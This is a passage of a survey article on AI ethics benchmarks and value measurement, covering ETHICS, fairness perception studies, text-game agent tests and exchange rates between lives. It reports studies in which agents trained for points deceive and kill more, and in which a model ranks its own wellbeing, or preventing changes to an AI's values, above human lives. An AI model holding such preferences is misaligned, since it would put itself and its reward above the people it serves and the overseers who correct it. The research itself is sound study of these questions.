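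To estimate the influence of culture, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten workers in India label each short commonsense test item. The majority answer matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. In the main text, they treat the remaining 6% as a sign of cultural disagreement, but in an appendix they suspect that idioms and misunderstandings account for many of the mismatches. The items had already been filtered for agreement, so the figure indicates that two groups of English speakers largely agree on uncontroversial examples. It is weak evidence of how much people in India and America agree about ethics in general.

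### Fairness as a part of justice

Hendrycks and colleagues used the justice part to argue against formal fairness criteria. They noted that the statistical criteria conflict with one another and are unsuitable in many situations. Individual fairness needs a measure of similarity between people, and they knew of no practical system that had learned one. They thought even a learned measure would reduce complex ideas in law and justice to a simple mathematical constraint. Steinhardt, a co-author, had already made that complaint in a 2018 article with Zachary Lipton.

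The ETHICS dataset treats fairness as one aspect of justice, which it divides into impartiality (treating like cases alike) and desert (giving people what they deserve). Its creators wrote that letting fairness alone stand for machine ethics would be "simplistic and arbitrary". For the impartiality items, a worker described how a character usually treats someone, then wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for behaving differently.

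These items test whether a model can recognize a relevant reason, which group statistics do not measure. They cannot replace those statistics, because no item measures what happens to groups. A model could label every justice item correctly and still produce risk scores with very different false positive rates for two groups. ETHICS is also limited by its agreement filter, which excludes questions on which people disagree, as informed people did about which of COMPAS's errors mattered.

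Hendrycks and colleagues added that theirs was the first work they knew of to evaluate fairness with human judgments "rather than starting from a mathematical definition". As worded, this is incorrect, because Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues had already surveyed 576 people about COMPAS in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018). They asked whether it was fair for bail decisions to use each of ten kinds of information, such as a defendant's current charges, school grades or friends' arrests. They called their approach descriptive, in contrast to the normative approach of most fairness research.

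Most respondents judged five of the ten kinds of information unfair to use. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed eight properties that might explain the answers, including relevance, reliability, privacy and whether the information concerned something the defendant had chosen. From a person's ratings of an item on these properties, they could predict with over 85% accuracy whether that person would judge it fair to use. In a pilot survey, relevance was the most common reason, cited in 74% of responses. The two properties closest to the usual concern with discrimination did not significantly improve the predictions.

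The respondents often disagreed, mostly over quasi-factual matters such as whether an attribute causes people to reoffend. Those who assessed these matters the same way reasoned similarly. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore hoped that better data could settle part of the dispute. A dataset of verdicts alone could not have shown why respondents disagreed, and filtering for agreement would have removed many of the answers.

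Their survey was one of several. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) describes a study that asked people which attributes of a defendant an automated decision could acceptably use, as a step towards fairness measures for that setting. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) cites a 2018 study of how just people found algorithmic decisions. By 2021 the literature was large enough for a systematic review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*.

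A narrower version of the claim may be true. The earlier researchers asked what people thought of an algorithm, while Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict people's everyday judgments about impartiality. But their bibliography suggests limited contact with this side of fairness research. It includes a 2017 paper on mathematical constraints co-written by Krishna Gummadi but omits a survey he co-wrote a year later. The ETHICS paper therefore presents fairness research as mathematical, although some fairness researchers had already been surveying the public.

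### Criticism of the dataset

In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) used moral theory, psychology and the evaluation of prompts to examine whether ETHICS is a valid test. They concluded that a valid test of ethics depends on a clear understanding of what ethics is and how it relates to empirical phenomena.

One objection in Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin's self-described "preliminary critique" concerns the gap between knowing moral theory and acting morally. Hendrycks and colleagues had claimed only to measure knowledge, although they hoped it might eventually help guide a system's behaviour.

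Hendrycks and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In their 2020 datasheet, they answered "Unknown" to a question about errors in the dataset and said they had no plans to update it.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 items instead of using ETHICS as it stood, because a model could solve many of the original items through factual plausibility or superficial word cues. In an invented example, a model that knows plastic plants need no water can accept "But they're plastic" as an excuse for not watering them, without understanding anything about duty. The researchers acknowledge that the selection reflects their own view of which items have moral substance.

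A correct answer could show knowledge of what is right or of what most people think is right. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the commonsense part tests knowledge of what *should be*, unlike earlier tests of what *is*. But their GPT-3 prompt for the justice and deontology items asked whether "most people" would find a statement reasonable, which is a descriptive question. Some later papers are more explicit. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), on training strong models with help from weaker ones, used a prompt that asks what "a normal (American) person" would find acceptable. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses 2,000 ETHICS items to test whether social pressure changes a model's verdict, and states that it does not treat the labels as objective moral truth.

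*SafetyBench* (2023) draws on the justice and commonsense parts of ETHICS for a broad safety test, so everyday moral judgments count towards a model's safety score. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2024) combines ETHICS with a purpose-built dataset to look for bias in language and vision models. Using a safety dataset to study fairness is the kind of exchange that Hendrycks and colleagues had hoped for. The justice labels in ETHICS were evidently not enough for that study, since the researchers had to build another dataset for practical applications.

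### High scores, unevenly spread

Models came close to the human level on some items within two years. *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (2022) reports that a simple prompting technique raised GPT-3's accuracy on the short commonsense items from near-human to "super-human". The researchers could still write new examples that the system mislabelled, and they presented the result as a warning against relying on benchmark numbers.

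Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues thought in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) that models were beginning to reach the maximum score on moral benchmarks generally. They also worried about contamination, in which the test items were already in a model's training data. ETHICS is exposed to this problem because its items have been online since 2020 and the Reddit posts for longer. Galatolo and colleagues instead built a test of explicit moral reasoning and tried it on open models. The results varied considerably, and the models were particularly weak at abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible explanation.

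Recent ETHICS scores vary widely between parts of the dataset. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes a method that improves a model's answers without human labels. The method raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarianism. Llama 3.1-70B, a much larger model, went from 76% to 82% on utilitarianism. The paper attributes the difficulty of utilitarianism to weighing consequences across many people, but the items only require judging how pleasant a scenario is for one person.

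More elaborate prompts do not always improve accuracy. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B reached 91.4% on ETHICS when asked directly. Prompting it to review and correct its own answers lowered accuracy to 82.0% and used about 25 times as much text. The 91.4% is not directly comparable with the 71.0% average from 2020, because that average included the strict group scores.

A model's score can also depend on the language of the test. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports results for ETHICS items in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, using weighted F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 in English and 0.13 in Hindi on one part of the dataset, but 0.87 in English and 0.93 in Hindi on another. Since 0.13 is far worse than a coin toss would score, the low Hindi result may come from a problem with the translation or the answer format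 rather than a different moral outlook in Hindi texts.

A model can also agree with people on clear cases and still differ from them in broader moral outlook. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared models with a nationally representative sample of people on a standard moral psychology questionnaire, which covers several "foundations" of moral judgment that people weigh differently. The models differed from the human sample and from one another, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. If the finding holds for later models, better scores on a test like ETHICS may not bring a model closer to the public's values as a whole.

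### Irrelevant details

If a model has stable moral judgments, morally irrelevant details should not change them. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, by Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), tested this idea, which they took from psychological research on people. They collected 60 "distractors", half of them short stories and half images, divided equally into positive, neutral and negative. A positive story might describe a pleasant picnic, and a negative one a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which could reasonably excuse someone from a duty.

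Shaw and colleagues placed the stories before items from three collections of written moral judgments: MoralChoice (1,367 scenarios with two possible actions), 500 everyday situations from Norm Bank, and 250 posts from the Reddit forum that supplied the long ETHICS examples. They did not test ETHICS itself. For MoralChoice, they measured

$$\mathrm{MMAP} = \frac{p(a_f)}{p(a_f) + p(a_v)}$$

where *p*(*a*<sub>f</sub>) is the model's probability of choosing the action that follows a moral rule and *p*(*a*<sub>v</sub>) its probability of choosing the one that violates it.

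In scenarios with a clearly better action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, negative stories lowered this measure by more than 30% on average for Llama-3.2-3B. This figure overstates the effect of emotion, because any story, even a cheerful one, lowered this model's score. Compared with neutral stories, the largest average drop from negative ones was a little over 10%. On Norm Bank, negative stories raised Qwen3-4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" by more than 20%. The images had much weaker effects.

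Three of the four main models were small, with three or four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The fourth, GPT-4.1, was much steadier and showed no significant change on Norm Bank or the Reddit posts. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in clear-cut scenarios reduced the effect but did not remove it, and an instruction to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Not every current model is so easily swayed, but a benchmark that presents each scenario alone cannot detect the problem in those that are.

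### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues compared verdicts and reasons on the same items. They took 100 items from each part of ETHICS and had each one labeled by three people from a pool of five with a broadly Central European background. In three of the parts, the annotators also chose reasons from a fixed list. Seven models did the same.

The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of verdicts. The annotators agreed with each other at about the same rate, 88.1%, so the models had little room to improve on this measure.

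To compare reasons, Machidon and colleagues used Jaccard overlap, the number of reasons that two lists share divided by the number of different reasons in both together. If a person chooses harm and disrespect, and a model chooses harm and dishonesty, the overlap is one third. Their averages were:

| Pairs compared | Commonsense morality | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 0.420 | 0.265 |
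| Human with model | 0.350 | 0.235 |
| Strongest models with each other | 0.687 | 0.478 |

The models' reasons overlap little with people's, but people's reasons also overlap little with one another's. The gap between models and people is therefore smaller than it first appears, especially in deontology. The close agreement among the strongest models is more striking.

The evidence is clearer that people and models differ in how often they choose each reason. In one item, someone asked about paying cash at a toll booth replies that they owe nothing because the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called the case morally wrong. The deontology items generally followed this pattern: "irrelevant" was the most common human choice, at 37.9%, and "morally wrong" was the most common for the strongest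 models, at 57.0%. People mentioned promise-keeping more often than any other principle in these items, and the models chose it much less often.

Justice produced more disagreement over the verdicts themselves. All three annotators thought the truck seller could reasonably expect a recommendation from the customer. The strongest models labeled that expectation unreasonable, apparently by applying a more formal standard of entitlement. The example is small, but it concerns what one person owes another, which Hendrycks and colleagues thought human judgments could capture better than a formula.

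*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports more favourable results. It used 100 cases from MoReBench, a test with human-written lists of the considerations a good moral analysis should mention. Models wrote their own lists, and those from the best models included 89% of the human-written considerations. This is compatible with the results of Machidon and colleagues, because a model that can name nearly every relevant consideration may still select different ones when it has to justify a verdict. Neither study shows that the stated reasons caused the verdicts.

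One possible remedy is to train models on the quality of their arguments. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with a small model, Gemma-4 4B. They extracted 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that the competing duties in each could not both be met. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma, judged them in pairs and learned from the winners.

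The model's verdicts became steadier after training. On difficult MoralChoice scenarios, reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But it sided with whoever was telling the story almost as often as before (44.0% of the time, down from 45.3%), and it became more likely to accept the user's framing of a problem. Its accuracy on a test that asks for the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

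## Experiments on how agents behave and whose lives models value

A program can label theft as wrong and still steal when a game awards points for stolen goods. In 2021, Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Dawn Song, who had all worked on ETHICS, and other researchers tested whether moral knowledge could change what a program does. In 2025, Hendrycks and a different team linked value learning directly to group fairness by asking language models to choose between outcomes, including lives saved in different countries.

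### Jiminy Cricket, 2021

In a text adventure, the player types commands such as "take lamp", and the game describes what happens and awards points. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 of these games by Infocom, a leading 1980s publisher. A team of students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code. They marked each place where something morally significant could happen, and recorded whether it was good or bad, whether it affected the player or others, and how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. An act labelled "bad" is bad in some respect, though other considerations might outweigh that.

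When human experts played the games for the maximum score, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by these labels. Hendrycks and colleagues called this "reward bias" and compared it to the biases that language models pick up from their training text, citing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The comparison applied an idea from AI ethics to a program's incentives.

Their agent learned by reinforcement, which means trying actions and adjusting to the points that follow. A small language model, GPT-2, proposed commands, and a second network estimated the value *Q* of each command in points. The researchers then added an "artificial conscience", a classifier trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. It turned each command into a sentence, such as "I take purse.", and scored how immoral it was. The agent chose by a corrected value:

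$$Q'(c, a) = Q(c, a) - \gamma \cdot \mathbf{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

Here *c* is the situation, *a* is the command and *f*(*a*) is the immorality score. The bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold *τ* and 0 otherwise. The penalty *γ* was 10, which was large enough to rule out nearly any command that the classifier flagged.

Suppose the agent faces a locked door and a sleeping guard, and the threshold is 0.5. All the numbers in this example are invented:

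| Command | *Q* | *f* | *Q*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take purse | 6.0 | 0.93 | −4.0 |
| Ask guard for key | 4.5 | 0.04 | 4.5 |
| Pull lever | 3.0 | 0.06 | 3.0 |

Adding the classifier makes the agent ask for the key instead of taking the purse. But the classifier scores only the command, not the situation, so "I pull lever." would still look harmless even if the lever dropped a cage on the guard.

Each immorality figure below is the total severity of all the bad acts towards others in one attempt at a game. Completion is the share of the remaining points that the player earned.

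| Player | Immorality | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 2.75 | 0.88 |
| Trained agent | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Trained agent with classifier | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Trained agent with the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100 |

The classifier reduced immorality by 39% while barely lowering scores, and the reduction appeared in 22 of the 25 games. Yet the classifier was right on only 63.4% of the hard commonsense items in ETHICS. Replacing it with the true labels removed nearly all the harm, so most of the harm that remained with the classifier came from its mistakes. This is good evidence that better moral judgment can improve agents' conduct when designers make them act on it.

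The evidence on how many points an agent must give up to avoid harm is weaker. The trained agent earned less than 4% of the available points, even though the researchers started it from five different places in each game. A competent player might have to give up much more, since even the human experts, who avoided unnecessary harm, did a good deal of harm in finishing the games.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a classifier trained on the utilitarian part of ETHICS. Total immorality was higher with this classifier, at 2.44, but acts of the worst degree fell from 0.054 to 0.040 per attempt. The choice of moral theory therefore affected which harms the agent avoided. The researchers did not regard their labels as a final code of ethics and strongly discouraged using them in deployed systems.

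### MACHIAVELLI, 2023

Alexander Pan, Hendrycks and others released the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023. It has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenarios, and the player picks from a list of actions instead of typing. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe its three groups of labels:

- **Ethical violations** are breaches of a rule, in thirteen types that include deception, killing, stealing, spying and unfairness.
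- **Disutility** counts the scenarios in which the agent makes other characters worse off.
- **Power** is the agent's ability to influence the world, through physical energy, money, other characters' wellbeing or social standing.

Unfairness here is something one character does to another. The label does not measure whether an agent treats groups of people differently.

Mujtaba and colleagues compared several agents on ten of the benchmark's test games. The harm scores below are relative to a player that chooses at random, which scores 100:

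| Agent | Points | Violations | Power | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 | 104 | 101 | 98 |
| Llama 2 7B with a moral prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 99 | 101 |

Training for points raised the score to about two and a half times the random player's and increased violations by 62%. Adding an artificial conscience, similar to the one in Jiminy Cricket, removed most of the extra violations and kept 93% of the points. Reward and good conduct did conflict, but the agent could avoid much of the harm with a small loss of points. The random player is only a baseline, since choosing at random is not a standard of good conduct.

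The moral prompt had little effect in this test. Pan's team had used GPT-4, but Mujtaba and colleagues replaced it with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, so that others could reproduce the results. Llama scored barely more points than the random player, with or without the prompt, so the test gives little information about whether a moral instruction would restrain a model that can play the game.

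The labels can also mislead when an agent has good reason to break a rule. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024), which compares GPT-4 agents with and without an ethics prompt, points out that an agent may have faced situations where betrayal was more ethical. For example, betraying a gang leader to free a hostage would count against the agent. The total number of violations therefore doesn't show whether an agent behaved worse or faced harder choices.

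Mujtaba and colleagues proposed a way to steer an agent after training. Their classifiers predict which actions involve harms such as killing or deception, and a setting from 0 to 1 determines how much weight these predictions have against the agent's own preferences. At a setting of 0.5, an agent steered away from killing killed about as often as the random player, down from 162% of that rate. At a setting of 1, it killed at 50% of the random player's rate, but the steered agents scored no better than chance. An operator can also use the same classifiers in reverse to make an agent *more* likely to kill or deceive.

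### Agents in 2025

Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest as tests of what agents can do. Later work put newer language models into less scripted settings. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, and a public goods game, in which each player gains by leaving others to contribute. They placed each game in three stories that gave the player a moral reason to cooperate. The frontier models they tested differed substantially in how often they acted morally. Their behaviour also changed with the type of game, the story, the opponent's conduct and whether the player's survival was at stake.

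*Survival Games* (2025) describes an experiment in which agents compete for scarce food. The researchers wanted to follow conduct over time because they saw MACHIAVELLI's scenarios as predefined and short-term, but they kept many of MACHIAVELLI's labels. For example, they labelled one agent as spying because it watched a neighbour for chances to get extra food from him. These results make it hard to give an agent a single moral score, because the score would depend heavily on the setting.

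### Forced choices and the utility model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models about their preferences rather than watching them play games. Mazeika and Hendrycks had both worked on Jiminy Cricket, and most of the team was at the Center for AI Safety. The team suspected that models had acquired values nobody had chosen, and treated this as a safety problem.

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because some models always answer "A" when they have no preference. Averaging over the two orders turns those answers into an even split.

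They then fitted a random-utility model, which gives every outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*² for inconsistency. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$p_{xy} = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If *x*'s average is higher by 0.5 and both variances are 0.125, *z* is 1 and the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose *x* half the time.

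If a model answered at random, no set of utilities would predict its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities predicted larger models' choices better, and that these choices were more consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

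### Exchange rates between lives

For the comparison between countries, the outcomes were numbers of lives, such as 10 lives in one country and 100 in another. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country *X*:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

*N* is the number of lives, *a* is how quickly utility rises with that number, and *b* is the utility of a single life. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers at which two curves give the same utility. If the countries share the same slope *a*, then *N* lives in *X* match *M* lives in *Y* when

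$$\frac{N}{M} = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}$$

With invented values of 0.5 for the slope and 1.15 for the gap between *b*<sub>Y</sub> and *b*<sub>X</sub>, ten lives in *X* equal one in *Y*. Halving the gap lowers the rate to about 3 to 1. Halving the slope instead raises it to about 100 to 1, although the model's preference between single lives has not changed. The rate therefore depends on how much the model's utility rises with the number of lives, as well as on how it ranks countries. Because the rate is an exponential, modest changes in utility produce large changes in it.

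GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the model might deny favouring one country over another if asked directly.

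These figures spread well beyond safety research. The Substack writer Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, applied a similar method to newer models and compared lives by race and sex. Only Grok 4 Fast valued the groups roughly equally, while the others valued white people or men much less than other groups. Pirate Wires, an online publication, republished the piece as evidence of political bias and put GPT-4o's original ratio between Nigerian and American lives at roughly 20 to 1. Arctotherium's results suggest that the pattern was not peculiar to GPT-4o, but because they came from a similar method, they cannot show whether that method measures what it seems to.

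### Retraining towards a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with better ones, using a citizens' assembly as their standard. In such an assembly, randomly selected people discuss a contested question and try to agree. This resembles the public debate that Dwork and colleagues wanted over their measure of similarity. Mazeika and colleagues simulated the assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B play six people per question, with ages, jobs, incomes and other traits from US census data and a randomly assigned party affiliation. The simulated citizens voted without discussing the question.

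The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the share of votes for each outcome on 10,196 questions. On 2,550 other questions, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. It also moved away from the left-leaning cluster that contained most models on a chart of political preferences. The test questions drew on the same pool of 373 outcomes as the training questions, so the gain partly reflects new pairings of outcomes the model had already seen.

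This shows that ordinary training can change a model's answers to forced choices, but the new answers may not match what an actual assembly would decide, because the training target was another model's simulation of Americans. Mazeika and colleagues also did not report new exchange rates between lives after the retraining, so it is unclear whether the retraining corrected the most disturbing result.

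When the researchers measured the exchange rates, they treated unequal valuation of groups as a hazard to find and remove, which neither the 2016 nor the 2021 agenda had done. Their remedy, however, returned to the value learning of the 2021 agenda.

### Adding a neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o using two rating scales. The four-point scale forced the model to lean towards one country in each pair, and GPT-4o again favoured some countries. The five-point scale added a "No preference" option, which GPT-4o chose for every pair, so all 11 countries received the same score.

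Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their numbers are not directly comparable with the originals. But their result undermines the claim that GPT-4o must value lives unequally. A person forced to choose between two equally good charities might always pick the one closer to home without thinking it ten times as valuable, and averaging over the order of the options would not remove that preference.

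The neutral answer may also mislead, because GPT-4o may have learned that equality is the acceptable reply to an open question about nationality. The forced choice may reveal preferences that this reply hides. Which format matters more depends on how the model is used. A chatbot discussing foreign aid can say that all lives count equally, but a system that ranks patients for the last hospital bed has to put one ahead of another.

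Dylan Hadfield-Menell had co-written the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, so this objection to a value-learning experiment came from a founder of value learning rather than a fairness researcher who opposed the whole approach.

### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues had tested their method by translating the questions, changing their wording and spelling, renaming the options and placing unrelated software logs before the questions. The utilities before and after these changes were strongly correlated. But when outcomes range from receiving ten dollars to global devastation, their overall order can hold while small gaps between utilities shift, and the exchange rates depend on those gaps.

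The original question can also be read another way, because models had to choose the preferable state of the world without being told that the people in the rejected option would die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and prefer the more surprising good news, without judging whom to save. When an informal rerun with the released code spelled out who would die under each option, GPT-4o's rate fell from about six American lives per Japanese life to about 1.7.

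Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested how models' preferences vary with the task they are given. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among 50 outcomes, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were similar across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

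A change of that size would turn a rate of 10 to 1 into about 4 to 1, which is still very unequal, but it could reverse a rate of 2 to 1. For one pair in ten, the rate varied by a factor of about 22 or more. Outcomes about human life were among the least stable. When the task was a school essay, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three settings. A finding that a model values itself above people may therefore hold for one kind of task but not another.

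Trhlik and colleagues also re-examined an audit of geographic bias by Kerche and others, which put 20.3 million paired questions about places to GPT-4o-mini and concluded that it systematically favoured the richer countries of the "Global North". When the new study asked subjective questions, such as which of two countries had cooler people or a more interesting culture, Mistral, Qwen and Claude models leaned towards the Global South. All five models leaned further north when the prompt named no task. In *Utility Engineering*, by contrast, GPT-4o valued American lives below those in China and Pakistan. A model may therefore favour one group of countries in questions about culture and another in questions about lives, so "biased towards the North" is too general a description.

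### Stated preferences and actual work

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they claim to prefer. They first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models and again found coherent rankings. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, which supports the claim that the answers are orderly.

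The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would pay for some outcome if the model's entry won. One version named an outcome the model had ranked highly, such as saving lives of a favoured nationality or religion, and the other named one it had ranked low. Other models compared the two entries without knowing which version each came from.

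| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" at the task | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The others show that the models could produce better or worse work and that the judges could detect the difference. Quality fell when the purpose was plainly harmful, so the models did respond to consequences, but their own rankings of nationalities, religions, animals and policies had no measurable effect on quality.

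That is strong evidence against treating the rankings as motives that drive effort, but weaker evidence about advice. Zhou and Ackerman cite related work by Slama and others, also from 2026, in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and their refusals. A charity that asked a model where to send money might therefore see an effect that did not appear in an essay competition.

### Comparison with discrimination audits

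An ordinary discrimination audit tests a real decision. In the classic form, a researcher sends employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hiring system invites 300 of 1,000 applicants to interview under one set of names and 240 of 1,000 under another. Since the applications are otherwise identical, the names caused the gap of six percentage points. Fairness researchers can interpret these rates, and the outcome matters to the applicants.

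An exchange rate is not based on such a decision. It is neither a selection rate nor an error rate, so it does not correspond to any of the group criteria in the COMPAS dispute. A rate of 1 to 1 between two countries also does not show that a hiring or lending system would treat their citizens alike. However, forced choices let researchers compare groups that never compete for the same job and look for patterns before a system has any users. They are best suited to suggesting what auditors should examine.

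Changing the set-up can also distort an audit. Khan and colleagues built a simulated hiring test from technology-sector cover letters, which GPT-4o rewrote in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. The letters differed in tone but not in the applicant's name or group, so this was not a standard discrimination audit. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before rating the letters significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did telling them to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. An auditor who tested only one prompt could easily miss or exaggerate a bias in the finished product.

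The games are similarly limited as evidence about deployed systems. They show that training for a narrow score can increase harm and that a moral classifier can reduce it, and both effects could occur in an agent rewarded for finishing office tasks. But the effect sizes measured in the games do not apply to an office agent, because an agent that steals in a heist story is partly following the plot. To estimate how much harm an office agent causes, researchers would have to observe it with the tools, instructions and permissions it has at work.

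Trhlik and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a model's values also report the tasks used to measure them. Khan and colleagues would go further and have researchers publish their plan before the experiment, a practice from the social sciences, so that they cannot later pick the format that gave the most striking results.

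## Whether ethics and bias benchmarks measure more than general ability

A model's score on a moral or bias test can rise just because the model is larger or better trained. Presenting such a gain as progress on safety is called safetywashing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested which safety benchmarks make this possible. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, and Hendrycks, who led the work on ETHICS, proposed the study. The team was partly testing its own benchmarks, since Basart had also worked on ETHICS and another member, Alexander Pan, had worked on MACHIAVELLI.

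Ren and colleagues measured how safety problems relate to general ability because they thought verbal arguments were a poor guide to whether the two were separate. On bias, for example, one can argue either that a more capable model understands racism better and will avoid it when told to, or that it imitates the prejudices in its training text more exactly.

### How the capabilities correlation works

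The capabilities correlation is the rank correlation, across models, between a safety benchmark's scores and a measure of general ability. To get the measure of ability, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They put the scores in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighting of the tests along which the models differed most. With *w*<sub>j</sub> as the weight of test *j*, the capabilities score of model *i* is

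$$c_i = \sum_j B_{ij} w_j$$

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' ability scores.

They next scored the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. Finally, they calculated Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the models on the two measures. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

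where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

Here is an example with five invented models and two ability tests. Ranks run from 1 (lowest) to 5 and appear in brackets.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Moral test | Bias test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | −1.70 (1) | 58 (2) | 70 (3) |
| B | 40 | 20 | −0.85 (2) | 55 (1) | 88 (5) |
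| C | 50 | 15 | −0.52 (3) | 66 (3) | 61 (1) |
| D | 60 | 40 | 0.85 (4) | 74 (4) | 64 (2) |
| E | 70 | 65 | 2.22 (5) | 81 (5) | 79 (4) |

Because there are only two tests and they are positively correlated, both weights are 1/√2. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean in knowledge and 0.99 below it in maths, so its capabilities score is −(1.41 + 0.99)/√2, or −1.70. On the moral test, the squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the bias test, they add up to 22, so the correlation is −0.1. Ren and colleagues would write these correlations as 90% and −10%.

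A rank correlation does not depend on the size of the differences between scores. If the moral scores ran only from 80.1 to 80.5 in the same order, the correlation would still be 0.9. Ren and colleagues therefore also looked at how steeply scores rose with ability.

For comparison, they noted that the maths sections of two US college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%. Their own ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

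### What the bias benchmarks ask

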